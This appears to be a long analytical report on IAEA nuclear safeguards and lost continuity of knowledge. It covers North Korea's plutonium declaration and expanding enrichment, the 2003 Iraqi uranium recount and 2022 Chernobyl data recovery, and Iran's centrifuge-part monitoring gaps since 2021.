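The United States did not accept the November report as a full declaration. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *North Korea Nuclear Chronology* (2013) describes a tentative deal in April 2008 under which North Korea would account for its plutonium but only "acknowledge" American allegations about uranium enrichment and about its help for a reactor in Syria. In May, North Korea handed over about 18,000 pages of operating records from the reactor and the reprocessing plant, going back to 1986. On 26 June it gave China a formal declaration, which the governments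 never published. North Korean officials later told an American visitor that the declaration listed 30.8 kg of plutonium, while press reports at the time gave about 37 kg.

A rough calculation shows how hard it is to choose between these numbers. Hecker put the reactor's output at about 6 kg a year, so it could have made at most 26 kg between early 2003 and July 2007. Some 10 to 12 kg of this was still in the core, which leaves 14 to 16 kg in fuel that North Korea had already removed. Adding the 27.6 kg that de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt calculated for the rods unloaded in 1994 gives 42 to 44 kg going into the reprocessing plant. What came out depends on the losses:

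- If 10% went into the waste, as those two researchers assume, North Korea separated 37 to 39 kg.
- If 31% did, as in the small operation it declared in 1992, it separated 29 to 30 kg.

The declaration could therefore have been honest if North Korea's chemists still lost as large a share of the plutonium as they did in 1990. It could also have been honest if they lost only about 10% and the 30 kg excluded about 6 kg used in the 2006 test. Hecker's upper figure of 50 kg is not possible on these assumptions unless there was another source, such as fuel removed in 1989.

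The operating records could have narrowed the range. At 6 kg a year, hiding 8 kg would mean deleting about sixteen months of full operation from the reactor's logs and making the power readings, coolant temperatures and fuel charts match the shorter history across 18,000 pages. That would be difficult, but North Korea had years to prepare the records, so even consistent records could be false.

### The dispute over samples

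Samples would have provided evidence independent of North Korea's own records. Graphite from the reactor could have shown how much plutonium it had produced over its lifetime, for comparison with the logs. Particles from the reprocessing plant could have shown when the plutonium was separated, as they did in 1992. Dust from other sites might have shown whether anyone had handled enriched uranium there.

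The waste would have been the most direct evidence in the dispute over 30 kg, because it contained whatever plutonium the plant had failed to recover. Hecker reported that the plant still held all the high-level waste from its reprocessing campaigns, about 80 cubic metres. If all the lost plutonium was in that waste, a 10% loss would come to about 54 grams per cubic metre and a 31% loss to about 165 grams. Inspectors could easily have measured a threefold difference. Sampling would have been harder, since plutonium can settle at the bottom of a tank, and North Korea had already solidified some waste and moved it to another building.

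Washington had another reason to insist. North Korea had let American experts examine imported aluminium tubes that the United States suspected were for centrifuges, and had given them samples. American newspapers reported that laboratories found traces of enriched uranium on the tubes, and later on the pages of the operating records. The traces might have come from second-hand foreign equipment, so they did not prove that North Korea was enriching uranium, but they were hard to reconcile with its denials.

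The same episode probably hardened North Korea's position. Officials told Hecker that the military and industrial authorities were extremely unhappy about the access and the samples, and that nobody would visit the tube factory again. North Korea had learned in 1992 that a government knows what is in a document it hands over but cannot know everything a laboratory will find in a sample.

On 11 October 2008 the United States announced that North Korea had agreed to sampling and other forensic work, and removed the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. A month later North Korea's foreign ministry denied having agreed to this. It maintained that the written agreement allowed only site visits, document checks and interviews with technicians, and called anything more an infringement of sovereignty. North Korea also had a bargaining reason to wait, since it wanted each of its concessions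 matched and had not yet received all the promised fuel. Talks in Beijing in December ended without a verification protocol.

Hecker thought that stopping production mattered more than settling whether the stock was 30 or 50 kg. The arithmetic supports this for the short term, since a restarted reactor making 6 kg a year would produce 10 kg, the smallest amount in dispute, in less than two years. Waiting would also have done little harm while the plants stayed shut, because the graphite would not change in an idle reactor. The waste was more urgent, since North Korea wanted to treat it within about a year. For complete disarmament, though, Washington was right that records and interviews were not enough, because an error of 10 to 20 kg could conceal several weapons.

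### The second loss

The monitoring began to break down before the talks did. The United States had made North Korea's removal from the terrorism list conditional on a verification agreement, and in August 2008 North Korea suspended disablement. The IAEA's *Aplicación de salvaguardias en la República Popular Democrática de Corea (RPDC)* (2009) describes what happened next.

At North Korea's request, IAEA inspectors removed their seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant. They finished on 24 September and lost access to the plant that day. The IAEA (2008) told the press that North Korea planned to bring nuclear material into the plant a week later. On 9 October North Korea barred inspectors from the other facilities too. It reversed this on 13 October, two days after Washington's announcement. Inspectors could put their equipment back into the reprocessing plant, and the unloading of the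 reactor resumed the next day.

The reprocessing plant had gone without seals or cameras for at least nineteen days. This was probably too short for North Korea to separate plutonium, because Hecker had judged that reversing the disablement there would take months, and the spent fuel was at the reactor, where inspectors kept their access until 9 October. In March 2009 the IAEA reported that all the unloaded rods were still under containment and surveillance. However, workers could have moved or mixed waste at the plant in nineteen days, and a later count of fuel rods would not have detected that.

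The final break came in April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch. On 14 April, North Korea told the inspectors that it was ending all cooperation, restarting every facility and reprocessing the spent fuel. On 15 April, the inspectors removed the seals and switched off the cameras. International Business Times' *U.N. monitors exit plutonium site on N.Korea's demand* reported that the inspectors also turned the cameras to face the walls. The four-person team left on 16 April. The IAEA concluded that it could no longer monitor anything in North Korea or draw any conclusion about the country's nuclear activities.

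North Korea tested a second weapon in May. In November it announced that it had finished reprocessing 8,000 rods in August. This is plausible, since Albright estimated that reprocessing a load of that size could take as little as three and a half months. The fuel contained 10 to 12 kg of plutonium, of which North Korea would have recovered between 7 and 11 kg, depending on the losses. That range is much narrower than the one for 2003 to 2007, partly because this time outsiders knew what was in the pond when the inspectors left.

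### The hall shown in 2010

In November 2010 North Korea invited Hecker back and showed him a hall of centrifuges at Yongbyon. Its engineers said the hall held 2,000 machines with a yearly capacity of 8,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. This would be enough to make fuel for a small power reactor or, with the machines rearranged, highly enriched uranium for one or two weapons a year. The UN *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2011) records that North Korea also revealed it was building a new reactor.

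The hall was in a building of the fuel fabrication plant, which IAEA inspectors had monitored until April 2009. They would have noticed 2,000 centrifuges, so North Korea must have installed them in the following nineteen months. A country without earlier experience could hardly have made, tested and connected that many machines so quickly. North Korea had almost certainly developed them elsewhere, while its officials were telling Hecker that it had no enrichment programme. Monitoring had given reliable evidence about the building but no evidence about the workshops where the centrifuges were made.

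The IAEA had to learn about the hall from a visitor, Hecker. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Safeguards Report*, the agency interviewed him about the layout of the machines for its 2011 report. In February 2012, North Korea offered to suspend enrichment at Yongbyon and let the IAEA monitor the suspension, which would have given the agency a chance to see the hall for itself. The offer collapsed in April, after another rocket launch. It would have covered only Yongbyon, and North Korea now also enriches uranium at Kangson, near Pyongyang.

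### Watching from above

Since 2009 the IAEA has relied mainly on satellite images. These show construction well, and often show whether a reactor is running, because a running reactor must release heat. Burkhard and Bridges (2025), in *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site*, saw no cooling water flowing from the new light-water reactor, which was consistent with the IAEA's view that it had been shut down since early August 2025. To detect reprocessing, the agency watches for steam from the plant that serves the reprocessing laboratory. Steam that continues for months suggests a full campaign. Neither sign shows the quantity of plutonium, because a reactor at half power also discharges water, and steam does not show how many fuel rods workers have dissolved.

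Enrichment is harder to follow because centrifuges use little power and give off little heat. The discovery of the second enrichment plant at Yongbyon illustrates the problem:

- Analysts at Beyond Parallel, a project of an American research institute, dated the start of construction to mid-December 2024 and found the outside of the building largely complete by early June 2025.
- That month the IAEA reported that its size and features resembled those of the plant at Kangson.
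- In June 2026 state media published photographs of the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, among centrifuges. The IAEA compared them with satellite images taken during construction and identified the building.

The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) describes the resulting IAEA report of 28 August 2026. The strongest evidence about the inside of the Yongbyon building came from photographs that North Korea chose to release, which show centrifuges on two floors. The building has room for up to 28 cascades, which are groups of connected centrifuges. The report also gives indications that an annex at Kangson, built in 2024, began operating in January 2026. According to Financial News (2026), the agency could not confirm how many centrifuges each cascade contains, how well they perform or how much of the time they run.

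The expansion has continued since then. AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026) reports that North Korea began extending the original enrichment plant in mid-September and finished the exterior by late October. The 5 MWe reactor was probably still running, and the light-water reactor had been operating since April. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026) reports signs of more uranium mining and milling at Pyongsan and notes that the IAEA lacks the information to assess the light-water reactor's safety.

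VERTIC, a British non-profit that studies verification, used these observations to estimate in June 2026 that the three plants had a total capacity of 90,900 separative work units a year, more than eleven times the figure North Korea gave in 2010. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports VERTIC's conclusion that this capacity could produce about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. At 90% enrichment, that is between 13 and 14 significant quantities. If the centrifuges performed half as well as VERTIC assumes and ran half the time, annual output would be between three and four significant quantities. North Korea may also use some of the capacity to make fuel for the light-water reactor.

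Satellite images cannot show which of these cases is true. The difference between them is about ten significant quantities a year, whereas the 2008 dispute concerned 10 to 20 kg of plutonium, or at most two and a half significant quantities. Estimates of the arsenal are uncertain for the same reason. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* cites the Federation of American Scientists' figure of about 60 warheads, which is a reasonable central guess, but nobody has inspected the material on which it is based. The estimates might also omit a plant that is underground or in an ordinary-looking building.

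### What a return would need

The IAEA says it maintains "enhanced readiness" to verify North Korea's programme. In 2019 Yukiya Amano, then its head, said the agency could send inspectors within weeks of a request if its board approved. Such a request would be difficult to get, as North Korea's mission in Vienna said in September 2025 that the agency had "no legal right" to interfere in a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty.

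The monitoring required would also depend on what North Korea agreed to. Another freeze could work like the one in 2007, with seals and cameras on known plants. To verify the whole programme, the IAEA says it would need a declaration of all nuclear material and facilities, and it would have to check that nothing was missing. In 2009 the Security Council demanded that North Korea go beyond its safeguards agreement and give the agency access to any people, documents, equipment and sites the agency considered necessary. Hecker's list for the plutonium was similar: production records, reactor components, the reprocessing plant, and the waste and its storage sites.

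Uranium would need a different calculation, because a centrifuge plant has no graphite core that preserves a record of its output. It does leave depleted uranium. If the plants started with natural uranium, which contains 0.711% uranium-235, then

P = W × (0.711 − w) / (p − 0.711)

where P is the mass of enriched product, W the mass of depleted uranium, and p and w the percentages of uranium-235 in each. Suppose inspectors found 80 tonnes of depleted uranium containing 0.3%, roughly what a year at VERTIC's estimated rate would leave. If the product was 90% enriched, there should be about 368 kg of it. If the average in the depleted uranium was really 0.25%, there should be 413 kg, a difference of more than one significant quantity.

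The same 80 tonnes of depleted uranium could also have come from making 11.8 tonnes of reactor fuel enriched to 3.5%. Inspectors would have to find that fuel, in the light-water reactor or in storage, before they could rule out the 368 kg. North Korea could also lower the estimate by hiding some of the depleted uranium.

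## Iraq in 2003 and Chernobyl in 2022

War interrupted monitoring in Iraq in 2003 and at Ukraine's Chernobyl nuclear plant in 2022, whereas North Korea's government chose to end it. The IAEA later recovered most of the knowledge it had lost in Iraq and at Chernobyl. In Iraq the monitoring record was gone, but nearly all the uranium was still there to measure. At Chernobyl the instruments kept recording after their link to IAEA headquarters in Vienna failed.

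### The store near Tuwaitha

Location C was a storage site near the Tuwaitha nuclear complex, south of Baghdad. According to the IAEA (2003), it held 1.8 tonnes of low-enriched uranium and 500 tonnes of natural uranium, which had been under seal since 1991. Inspectors had sealed both the drums and the building. The IAEA said the UN Security Council had let Iraq keep this material after the 1991 Gulf War because it was not directly usable in nuclear weapons.

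The stock still mattered because it included about 50 significant quantities of natural uranium, which the IAEA sets at about 10 tonnes each. The low-enriched uranium contained 2.6% uranium-235, or about 47 kg, which is less than the significant quantity of 75 kg. A country with a working enrichment plant, which Iraq did not have in 2003, could have turned the low-enriched uranium into roughly 46 kg of uranium enriched to 90%.

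When inspectors withdrew from Iraq in 1998, they stopped looking for hidden weapons work under their Security Council mandate, but Iraq's ordinary safeguards agreement remained in force. According to an IAEA report republished by ReliefWeb, the agency's only work in Iraq for the next four years was an annual verification of the sealed uranium. One visit a year was reasonable for material that would take 3 to 12 months to convert into weapon components, since intact seals would indicate that it had not been disturbed between visits. Weapons inspections resumed in November 2002. Inspectors verified the uranium inventory that December and visited the store again in February 2003, a month before the American-led invasion.

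### The recount of June 2003

Looters broke into the store around April and seem to have wanted the barrels more than the uranium. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Experts Locate Uranium* reports that they took at least 20% of the containers but apparently dumped the contents first. Reuters found that local people were storing food and water in looted barrels, and that American defence officials could not tell whether any uranium was missing. Recovering barrels was not enough to find out, because somebody had to compare the contents with a verified list.

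The IAEA had such a list from December. It sent seven inspectors, who worked at the site from 7 to 23 June, for a total of up to 119 inspector-days. The recent worldwide average is about eleven inspector-days per location per year.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the Safeguards Agreement between the Republic of Iraq* (2003) reports that somebody had removed some of the seals. In the first of the two buildings, many containers were missing, many others were empty, and uranium compounds covered a large area of the floor. The second building had suffered little. One drum of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, was missing, but its contents were on the floor beside its old place, and two containers of waste had been tipped out.

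The looters had turned countable items into bulk material. The team gathered up the powder and put it into new containers, sorting it by type as far as possible because the compounds contain different amounts of uranium. For example, 100 kg of pure U₃O₈ contains about 85 kg of uranium, while 100 kg of uranium tetrachloride contains about 63 kg. Inspectors could not have compared the weight of a mixture with the inventory without analysing the mixture first. Dirt from the floor would also have added to the weight.

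The inspectors then re-verified the compounds, and many of the missing containers turned up. Dawn, citing the journal *Science*, quotes an unnamed IAEA official as saying that nearly all the missing material was back. Under terms set out by the US Department of Defense (2003), the IAEA was to reseal the rooms, buildings and containers when it had finished, which would start a new monitoring record from the June baseline.

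The IAEA estimated that at least 10 kg of uranium compounds could have been dispersed. It gave the example of a few grams of dust that might remain in each of about 200 emptied containers. Such dust would explain only part of the total, since 5 g per container comes to 1 kg.

The figure can hardly have come from subtracting one inventory from another. Ten kilograms is about 0.002% of the stock, while a systematic error of 0.1% in measuring all 500 tonnes would be 500 kg. Even if the inspectors had to remeasure only a tenth of the stock, the same error would be 50 kg. The estimate is also a minimum, so the recount could have missed the theft of a few tens of kilograms, though hardly the theft of 10 tonnes, which is a significant quantity. The IAEA therefore had good reason to judge that the dispersed material was not sensitive for proliferation. If the store had held plutonium, a loss of 10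 kg would have exceeded a significant quantity.

The Washington Times (2003) cites three anonymous American officials who said that an inventory of the site had found more radioactive material than the IAEA had catalogued. The officials did not know whether the American information was wrong or Iraq had moved material there before the war. The IAEA's report on the recount mentions no surplus uranium. The American inventory may have included radioactive sources, which do not appear in uranium accounts.

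### Limits on the mission

The United States let the inspectors in under the safeguards agreement, not under the Security Council's wider mandate. Coalition forces accompanied them throughout, and the Department of Defense insisted that the visit set no precedent for other inspections. The team leader, Brian Rens, told Reuters that the inspectors would not go beyond that one location.

OODA Loop (2003) summarises a press report that looters had broken into at least six other nuclear sites in Iraq, and that the IAEA had no information about more dangerous radioactive material. This material was probably radioactive sources of the kind used in medicine and industry, some of which were in a separate building at Location C. Nobody can make a nuclear explosive from such sources, but a few of them spread with ordinary explosives could contaminate a city district. There was also uranium under IAEA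 safeguards elsewhere in Iraq, mostly recovered from rubble, and the IAEA could only ask the occupation authority to protect it.

The low-enriched uranium did not stay under IAEA verification for long after the recount. According to the IAEA account forwarded in *Letter dated 6 July 2004 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 2004), the United States removed about 1.8 tonnes of uranium enriched to 2.6% on 23 June 2004, along with 3 kg of various low enrichments and about 1,000 highly radioactive sources, most of them from Location C. It had told the IAEA of its intention a year earlier and asked the agency to keep it confidential, but it did not report the transfer until a week afterward. The quantities agree well with the earlier inventory, but they are US figures, not IAEA measurements made at loading.

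IAEA inspectors later returned for an annual check of the uranium that remained in Iraq. According to UN News' *Iraq*, the teams responsible for the Security Council's disarmament mandate had still not returned since the war.

### The lost link at Chernobyl

Chernobyl no longer produces electricity, but inspectors still monitor its nuclear material. The site has three shut-down reactors, the reactor destroyed in 1986 and two stores for spent fuel. Before the war, cameras, seals and other unattended instruments sent data to Vienna continuously, which let the IAEA visit less often.

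| Date in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Russian forces take over the site. |
| 25 February | Ukraine sends the IAEA a special report that it has "lost control over nuclear material" there. |
| 27 February | Safeguards data stop reaching Vienna. |
| 8 March | The IAEA announces the loss. |
| 9–14 March | The site has no power from the grid and relies on diesel generators. |
| 31 March | Russian forces withdraw. |
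| 26–27 April | IAEA inspectors verify nuclear material, and technicians upgrade the instruments and install satellite links. |
| Early May | The IAEA has recovered all the stored data. Transmission works again from every facility but one. |
| Soon afterwards | Transmission is complete. |

The first public news sounded worse than the outcome. The Moscow Times' *IAEA Says Loses Contact With Chernobyl Nuclear Data Systems* (2022) correctly reported that remote transmission had failed. But the IAEA could not check whether the instruments were still recording, and so whether it had lost data or only the connection, until its technicians reached the site.

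The IAEA's *Update 74* (2022) states that the agency had fully recovered the data from all the unattended monitoring systems at Chernobyl. This was partly luck. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022), published that April, lists Ukrainian reports that, during the occupation, a communication centre was looted, laboratories were wrecked, and a server that transmitted radiation readings was damaged. The readings were for public safety and separate from the safeguards data, but similar damage to the IAEA's own equipment could have destroyed two months of monitoring data.

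Even a complete set of camera files may include images of little use. The operator could not maintain normal lighting during the power cut, and a camera in a dark hall records very little, as happened at the store where the truck tore out the lighting cable. The IAEA does not say whether the halls its cameras monitored went dark. If they did, most of the evidence for those five days would have come from the seals and any radiation monitors.

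### What the inspectors could conclude

The IAEA reported that continuity of knowledge at Chernobyl was re-established after its inspectors verified the material on 26 and 27 April. It announced the full recovery of the data later. The IAEA does not publish the details of the checks. Two days would not have been enough for a full set of measurements even at the example pond with 2,500 assemblies, so the inspectors probably checked seals, counted items and measured a small sample. The destroyed reactor needs different treatment because its fuel melted and nobody can count it.

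The recovered data add to the verification by helping rule out the possibility that someone removed an assembly in March and returned it before the inspectors arrived. They can't correct an error in the original baseline or reveal a well-made dummy that was already in place, though physical checks might.

At Zaporizhzhya, a much larger plant that Russian forces seized on 4 March 2022 and did not leave, six months without an inspectors' visit did more harm than 13 days without data transmission. Modern Power Systems' *Zaporizhzhya date link restored* reports that the plant's data link failed on 30 May and returned on 12 June. The cameras had kept recording, so the IAEA could download the missing images and review them. But the operator had also refuelled two reactors and left them open for inspectors to check the fuel, and the inspectors did not arrive until September. The IAEA's September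 2022 report to its board acknowledges that the agency had exceeded its own limit of 12 to 14 months between inventory checks at those reactors.

In April 2022 the IAEA reported no indication that declared material in Ukraine had been diverted, and no other proliferation concern. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2023) repeats the finding about proliferation after 27 safeguards missions there in 2022. The agency completed its planned work for the year, except that it could not carry out unannounced inspections and did not reach three small locations in combat zones.

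Finding no indication of diversion is weaker than concluding that there was none, because an agency that looked at nothing would also find no indication. The finding's value depends on how much the inspectors examined, and at Chernobyl they examined a good deal. The agency went further for 2023, when inspectors did the fieldwork needed to draw a conclusion on peaceful use, according to an IAEA review of the year quoted in TASS's *IAEA draws safeguards conclusion on peaceful use of nuclear material in Ukraine* (2023). For 2025, the agency still could not draw the broader conclusion, which covers the whole country.

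### Why recovery worked

The most important factor in Iraq was a recent baseline. The December inventory allowed seven inspectors to assess what was missing, which American troops at the site could not do. If the last full verification had been ten years old, the inspectors would have had trouble telling whether a shortage dated from the looting or from long before.

Countable items made it easier to verify the material at Chernobyl, where spent fuel assemblies are large, distinct and dangerous to handle without heavy equipment. They helped less in Iraq, because looters had emptied many of the drums. The Iraqi recount still succeeded because the powder remained nearby and only a loss of several tonnes or more would have mattered for weapons.

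Low weapons value explains less about Chernobyl, because spent fuel contains plutonium. Inspectors arrived 58 days after the link failed, which is within the fuel's conversion time of one to three months, although anyone taking the fuel would also have needed a reprocessing plant. It probably helped more that neither site could produce new nuclear material. The Chernobyl reactors had shut down permanently years before, and the Iraqi store had no uranium enrichment equipment. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on the present stock and did not have to work out what a running reactor or a centrifuge hall had produced in the meantime.

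Local records were decisive in establishing what had happened at Chernobyl, but they are not reported to have played a part in the Iraqi recount. Both recoveries depended on inspectors gaining access. In Iraq, the occupying power admitted them about two months after the looting. At Chernobyl, Ukraine welcomed the IAEA 26 days after the occupiers left.

### Were these easy cases?

These recoveries are largely a poor guide to what would happen if whoever controlled a site tried to deceive the inspectors, because nobody seems to have tried in either case. In Iraq, the looters wanted barrels. Russia had little reason to steal old fuel from Chernobyl because it has a large plutonium stock of its own, and Ukraine did not control the site for most of the gap. No one seems to have made dummy fuel assemblies or forged an inventory, so neither case tested the inspectors against those methods.

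The gap in monitoring was also less suspicious because an invasion caused it. An invasion interrupts monitoring whether or not anyone intends to divert material, so the interruption is hardly evidence of diversion, unlike a broken seal, which is rarely an accident. Inspectors still have reason to recount the material because war creates opportunities for theft, but they start with much less suspicion than when a government cuts the seals itself.

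Inspectors at Location C found broken seals, missing drums and powder all over the floor, but they still established that no quantity useful for a weapon was missing. This suggests that a good baseline and access to the material can make up for a complete loss of the monitoring record, at least in a storage facility. Accounting for the highly enriched uranium at Iran's bombed sites is much harder, because losing a few tens of kilograms would matter.

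The same wars also produced failures with material that was no more attractive to a weapon-maker. In November 2022, inspectors at a shelled research institute in Kharkiv verified over 98% of its nuclear material, but temporarily could not reach the rest because there was no electricity to lift a five-tonne shield plug. The dispute over Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, was political, and better cameras would not have resolved it. The Moscow Times' *Russia refuses to sign IAEA report over Ukraine reactor* reports that Ukraine's nuclear operator told the IAEA it could not answer for reactors there because it no longer had access to them. Russia rejected the IAEA's treatment of the site as Ukrainian.

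## Iran's centrifuges since 2021

IAEA cameras at Iranian workshops that make centrifuge parts continued recording after inspectors lost access in February 2021, but Iran kept the recordings and had the cameras removed in June 2022. Inspectors therefore have to work out how many centrifuges Iran built during the gap and where it took them, which they can't do by measuring what is in a store. At Chernobyl, instruments also continued recording after the data link failed, but the IAEA had those recordings about ten weeks later.

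### Why the 2015 deal covered parts

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), a nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It limited Iran to 5,060 operating centrifuges of its oldest model, the IR-1, and capped enrichment at 3.67% uranium-235. The deal's limits were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a weapon (Schiff, *Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline*, 2026).

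That margin would disappear if Iran had more centrifuges elsewhere. An ordinary safeguards agreement gives little protection against this because it tracks nuclear material, and a centrifuge contains none until someone feeds uranium gas into it. The negotiators therefore added monitoring of rotor tubes and bellows, two parts that are hard to make. A rotor tube is a thin-walled cylinder that spins at very high speed. Bellows are flexible joints between rotor sections that let a long rotor pass through speeds at which it would otherwise shake itself apart. Iran had to declare how many of each it made and held, and the IAEA continuously monitored the equipment that produced them.

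With those figures, inspectors could keep accounts for centrifuges much as they do for plutonium:

machines unaccounted for = opening stock + production − installed − in storage − broken

A count of installed centrifuges does not show how many Iran has in total. Inspectors had regular access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow until June 2025, so they knew how many centrifuges were there. But Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* warns that a table of these machines is "not an inventory of all centrifuges in Iran". It quotes a June 2024 statement by France, Germany and the United Kingdom that the IAEA did not know how many centrifuges Iran had or where they were.

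The last good figures for the other terms date from February 2021. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) reports that all declared rotor tubes, bellows and assembled rotors were then under continuous monitoring. However, Iran was already making rotor tubes from carbon fibre that was not under IAEA containment and surveillance, so inspectors could count the finished tubes but could not check the number against the raw material.

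### Recordings in Iranian hands

Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to stop inspections that went beyond the country's ordinary safeguards agreement. Two days before the requirement took effect on 23 February 2021, Iran and the IAEA agreed that, for up to three months, the cameras and other instruments would keep running and the recordings would stay in Iran. According to Press TV (2021), an Iranian state broadcaster, Iran's atomic energy organisation said it would share the recordings if sanctions were fully lifted within that time and would otherwise "erase them forever".

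Iran did not erase the recordings when the three months ended, but the arrangement became less and less clear. On 24 May, Iran and the IAEA agreed to extend it by a month. Four days later, Iran wrote that it had not extended the arrangement and had only decided to keep the existing recordings for up to a month. The IAEA reported that after 24 June it had only informal indications that its equipment was still running.

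The IAEA's standard practice is to service equipment at least every three months if it doesn't transmit data to Vienna. Inspectors replaced the storage media in late May, and Iran did not let them do so again until 20–22 September, nearly four months later. The IAEA says the media then went into storage under both its own seals and Iranian ones.

The seals could not stop Iran from destroying the media or refusing to hand them over. Inspectors also could not look at the pictures, so they might not learn for years that a camera had been pointing at the wrong machine. The arrangement was still sensible for a short interruption, because the alternative was to stop recording in February 2021. Its value depended on a revival of the nuclear deal, which was being negotiated at the time but did not happen.

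### Karaj

On 23 June 2021 an explosion damaged a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, where Iran made rotor tubes and bellows. Iran blamed Israel and removed the IAEA's four cameras. When inspectors saw them on 4 September, one had been destroyed, one was badly damaged and two looked intact. Inspectors recovered the storage media from three, but the recording unit and storage medium of the destroyed camera were missing.

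An Iranian official quoted in Press TV's *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021) said the storage device had been destroyed in the June attack. IAEA head Rafael Grossi doubted that it had simply vanished, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. Either could be right. The missing device probably mattered less than the dispute suggests, because it would have held about a month of pictures if inspectors had last exchanged it in late May, when they exchanged the others.

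The workshop then had no cameras for about six months. On 26 September Iran turned inspectors away at Karaj. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* reports that Iran told the IAEA in October that it had no legal obligation to let inspectors replace the cameras, and that it was investigating whether the attackers had used them. Grossi categorically rejected the idea that the cameras had helped the attackers. To settle the matter, the IAEA (2021) agreed to give Iranian security and judicial officials a sample camera to analyse, and it installed replacement cameras that December.

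By then the IAEA could not be certain that Karaj had produced nothing during the monitoring gap. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022), which dates the end of the gap to January 2022, doubted that the IAEA could establish whether Iran had diverted centrifuge components.

Iran also moved its production. It set up a new workshop at Esfahan, and in April 2022 it told the IAEA that it had taken all the Karaj machines for making rotor tubes and bellows to Natanz. Inspectors found them there, still under IAEA seals and therefore not running. According to the IAEA, its technicians installed cameras on 12 April before removing the seals, and Iran said production would begin the next day. The move to Natanz was well monitored, but activity at Esfahan remained unclear. Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, quotes the IAEA as saying that without the recordings it could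 not confirm whether production at Esfahan had begun.

### When recovery was still possible

On 8 June 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it would remove the monitoring equipment installed under the nuclear deal. Over the next three days inspectors took out 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at Iran's heavy water plant. They stored the equipment and its recordings under seal at the sites.

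Judging by the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), dated 9 June, the chance of recovery ended around 9 July 2022. The loss of data at Karaj had already put full continuity of knowledge over rotor tubes and bellows out of reach. If the equipment had been back within three to four weeks, the IAEA could still have used the surviving recordings to check whether Iran's declarations were consistent.

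The IAEA's assessments then became steadily more pessimistic. In September 2022, after 12 weeks, it expected considerable difficulty even if Iran supplied every record and the recordings proved complete. In November the IAEA wrote that it could eventually establish a new baseline, but with some uncertainty. A February 2023 report was the first to conclude that continuity of knowledge could no longer be restored, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Agrees to Increase Nuclear Transparency*.

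In May 2023 the IAEA reinstalled cameras at the Esfahan workshops, about eleven months after the removals. Financial Tribune, an Iranian newspaper, quotes an Iranian spokesman as saying about 10 of 29 removed devices had also been reinstalled at Natanz. The spokesman described the Esfahan workshop as the relocated Karaj production line, although inspectors had seen the Karaj machines at Natanz in April 2022. Iran may have moved them again or built a second set, and inspectors would need to know which.

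The new cameras did not restore verification. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) still gives February 2021 as the date the agency last verified centrifuge manufacturing.

### Iran's case for removing the cameras

Iran calls these arrangements "voluntary transparency measures" under a deal that it says others had broken. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits a year later, citing paragraphs 26 and 36, which it said gave it the right to stop complying. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, said there was no need for the cameras because the other parties had not kept their commitments, infonews.ca reported. In September 2022 an Iranian spokesman said the old verification system could return only if the other parties honoured the agreement, according to Dawn.

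This is a strong argument for the cameras in the workshops. Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement did not require them, and World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reports that Iran left in place around 40 other cameras that the agreement covered.

The argument is weaker in two other cases. Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1, which requires states to give early notice of new nuclear facilities. The IAEA maintains that Iran's safeguards agreement makes this a legal obligation, which Iran cannot suspend unilaterally. Iran also refused inspectors access to Karaj after signing a joint statement on 12 September 2021 that let them service "the identified equipment". The IAEA thought this included the equipment at Karaj. Iran's envoy, quoted by EA WorldView (2021), said it did not, because the site was still under investigation. The envoy added that decisions about the equipment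 were political and that the IAEA was not entitled to them.

The IAEA's finding that it has lost continuity of knowledge is based on a gap in its evidence, and that gap is the same regardless of who broke the deal or whether Iran was within its rights.

### Why the IAEA says it cannot restore this knowledge

The IAEA has found that it lost continuity of knowledge about the production and current stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. No IAEA instrument recorded their production between June 2022 and May 2023, so even if Iran released all the data it holds, there would be none for those eleven months.

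Measuring what Iran presents now wouldn't fill the gap. Inspectors know that the plutonium store should hold forty containers, so a count would reveal a missing one, but nobody outside Iran knows how many rotors there should be. If Iran made 15,000 but declared and presented only 14,000, the count would match the declaration. In *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), the IAEA accepted that it could not rule out production "significantly higher" than it had previously observed at the declared locations.

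Heavy water is used in reactors that can make plutonium from natural uranium. Iran had 131.4 tonnes of it in February 2021 and has declared a maximum production capacity of 20 tonnes a year. At that rate it could have added about 87 tonnes by June 2025, when air strikes stopped the plant. This limit is uncertain, because the IAEA confirmed 7 tonnes of production between its reports of November 2020 and February 2021, which works out at more than 20 tonnes a year. Iran also uses and exports heavy water, so a smaller stock today would not show that the rest had been hidden.

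Uranium ore concentrate, or yellowcake, is the raw material for enrichment. Under the nuclear deal, the IAEA could check that all of Iran's yellowcake went to its declared conversion plant. Without that check, some could have gone to a secret plant. Iran Watch, an American project that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, calculates that five weapons would take about 22 tonnes of natural uranium.

### The estimate of 1,300 hidden machines

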